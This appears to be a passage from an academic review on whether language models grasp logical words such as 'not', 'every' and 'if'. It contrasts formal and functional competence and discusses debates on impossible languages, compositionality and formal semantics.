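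Using the words "not", "every" and "if" takes both formal and functional competence. Formal competence includes knowing that "She drinks milk anymore" is wrong in standard English and that "She does not drink milk anymore" is right. Functional competence includes concluding from "Every guest has a badge" that a person without a badge isn't a guest. Models can do well on the first and badly on the second. Multilingual models almost always chose the right English sentence in pairs testing words like "ever", while even strong chatbots often gave the same answer to a question and its negation.

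Grammatical form and logical meaning are connected in language, so it is easy to read too much into a model's success on form. "Ever" can follow "no" and "few", which are downward monotone in their second position, but not "some", which isn't. A model that puts "ever" in the right places may have learned this logical property, or it may have learned a list of words that "ever" tends to follow. Only a test of the model's inferences could distinguish these explanations.

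Experiments on impossible languages measure only how well models learn linguistic form. Predicting altered text perfectly wouldn't show that a model could tell what follows from a sentence with "if", and a model that learned every impossible grammar could still reason correctly in English. The debate over impossible languages therefore can't settle whether models understand logical words as people do.

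An experiment could bring the two questions closer together by training one model on text with an invented quantifier that isn't conservative, such as "yreve", and another on text with a conservative one, then testing which inferences each model draws. This would test an impossible meaning instead of an impossible word order. The 2019 experiment with recurrent networks came closest, but its labelled objects made the two kinds of quantifier equally easy to learn.

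### Compositional meaning

A sentence's meaning depends on the meanings of its words and how the grammar combines them, a property called compositionality. Bolhuis and colleagues claim that models don't form the structures that determine meaning. The strongest evidence against this claim comes from sentences whose meaning depends on structure. GPT-4 nearly always picked the reading people preferred for the ambiguous sentences Kamath and colleagues collected. It did much worse when it wasn't shown the sentence, so it was using the sentence to choose. But it could have relied partly on which words tend to occur with which reading, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4 builds the structures linguists describe.

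Goodale and Mascarenhas, in *What ever happened to meaning?*, criticise Futrell and Mahowald from the other direction. They agree that usage-based linguistics, which explains language by patterns of use, fits well with language models, but object that Futrell and Mahowald's article dismisses formal semantics, which describes meaning with logic. As Futrell and Mahowald summarise Goodale and Mascarenhas's view, formal semantics explains little about words like "lion", and this is a strength because treating such words as placeholders lets researchers study the rules for combining meanings. Goodale and Mascarenhas think these rules are important for understanding human thought.

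Futrell and Mahowald use "green tea" to argue that compositionality comes in degrees, because knowing "green" and "tea" isn't quite enough to know what green tea is. Goodale and Mascarenhas reject the argument. Even if it holds for ordinary vocabulary, the example has little bearing on logical words such as "every". "Every guest drank green tea" implies that each guest drank green tea, however "green tea" gets its meaning.

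In reply, Futrell and Mahowald compare formal semantics to Mendel's laws of inheritance, which were correct and useful but became part of a larger science once biologists understood DNA. They also argue that if formal semantic structure is central to competence in a language, researchers should be able to find it in any system competent in that language. They suggest that language models may have developed on their own something similar to "Frege in Space", an earlier project that represented some words as lists of numbers and others as operations on those lists.

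The test assumes that models and people have the same kind of competence, which sceptics deny. If researchers looked for formal structure in a model and found none, a defender of formal semantics could say that people have it and models don't. Finding such structure would be more informative, because nobody built it in. The evidence about "not" is mixed. Zhou and colleagues found representations of whole phrases, which fit a compositional theory better than the looser process that Yoon and colleagues found.

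Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that a concept's meaning can come from its role, that is, its relations to other concepts, so a system could have meanings without any direct contact with the world. This is contentious for "lion", because a person can point at a lion, but it suits logical words such as "if" especially well. There is nothing to point at for "if", and much of its meaning plausibly lies in which conclusions it allows.

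If that is right, the inference tests also measure how much of the meaning of "if" a model has acquired. The models that read nearly every "if" as "only if" and the models that follow the truth table have each learned one role that "if" plays in English, whereas people tend to switch between its roles depending on the content.
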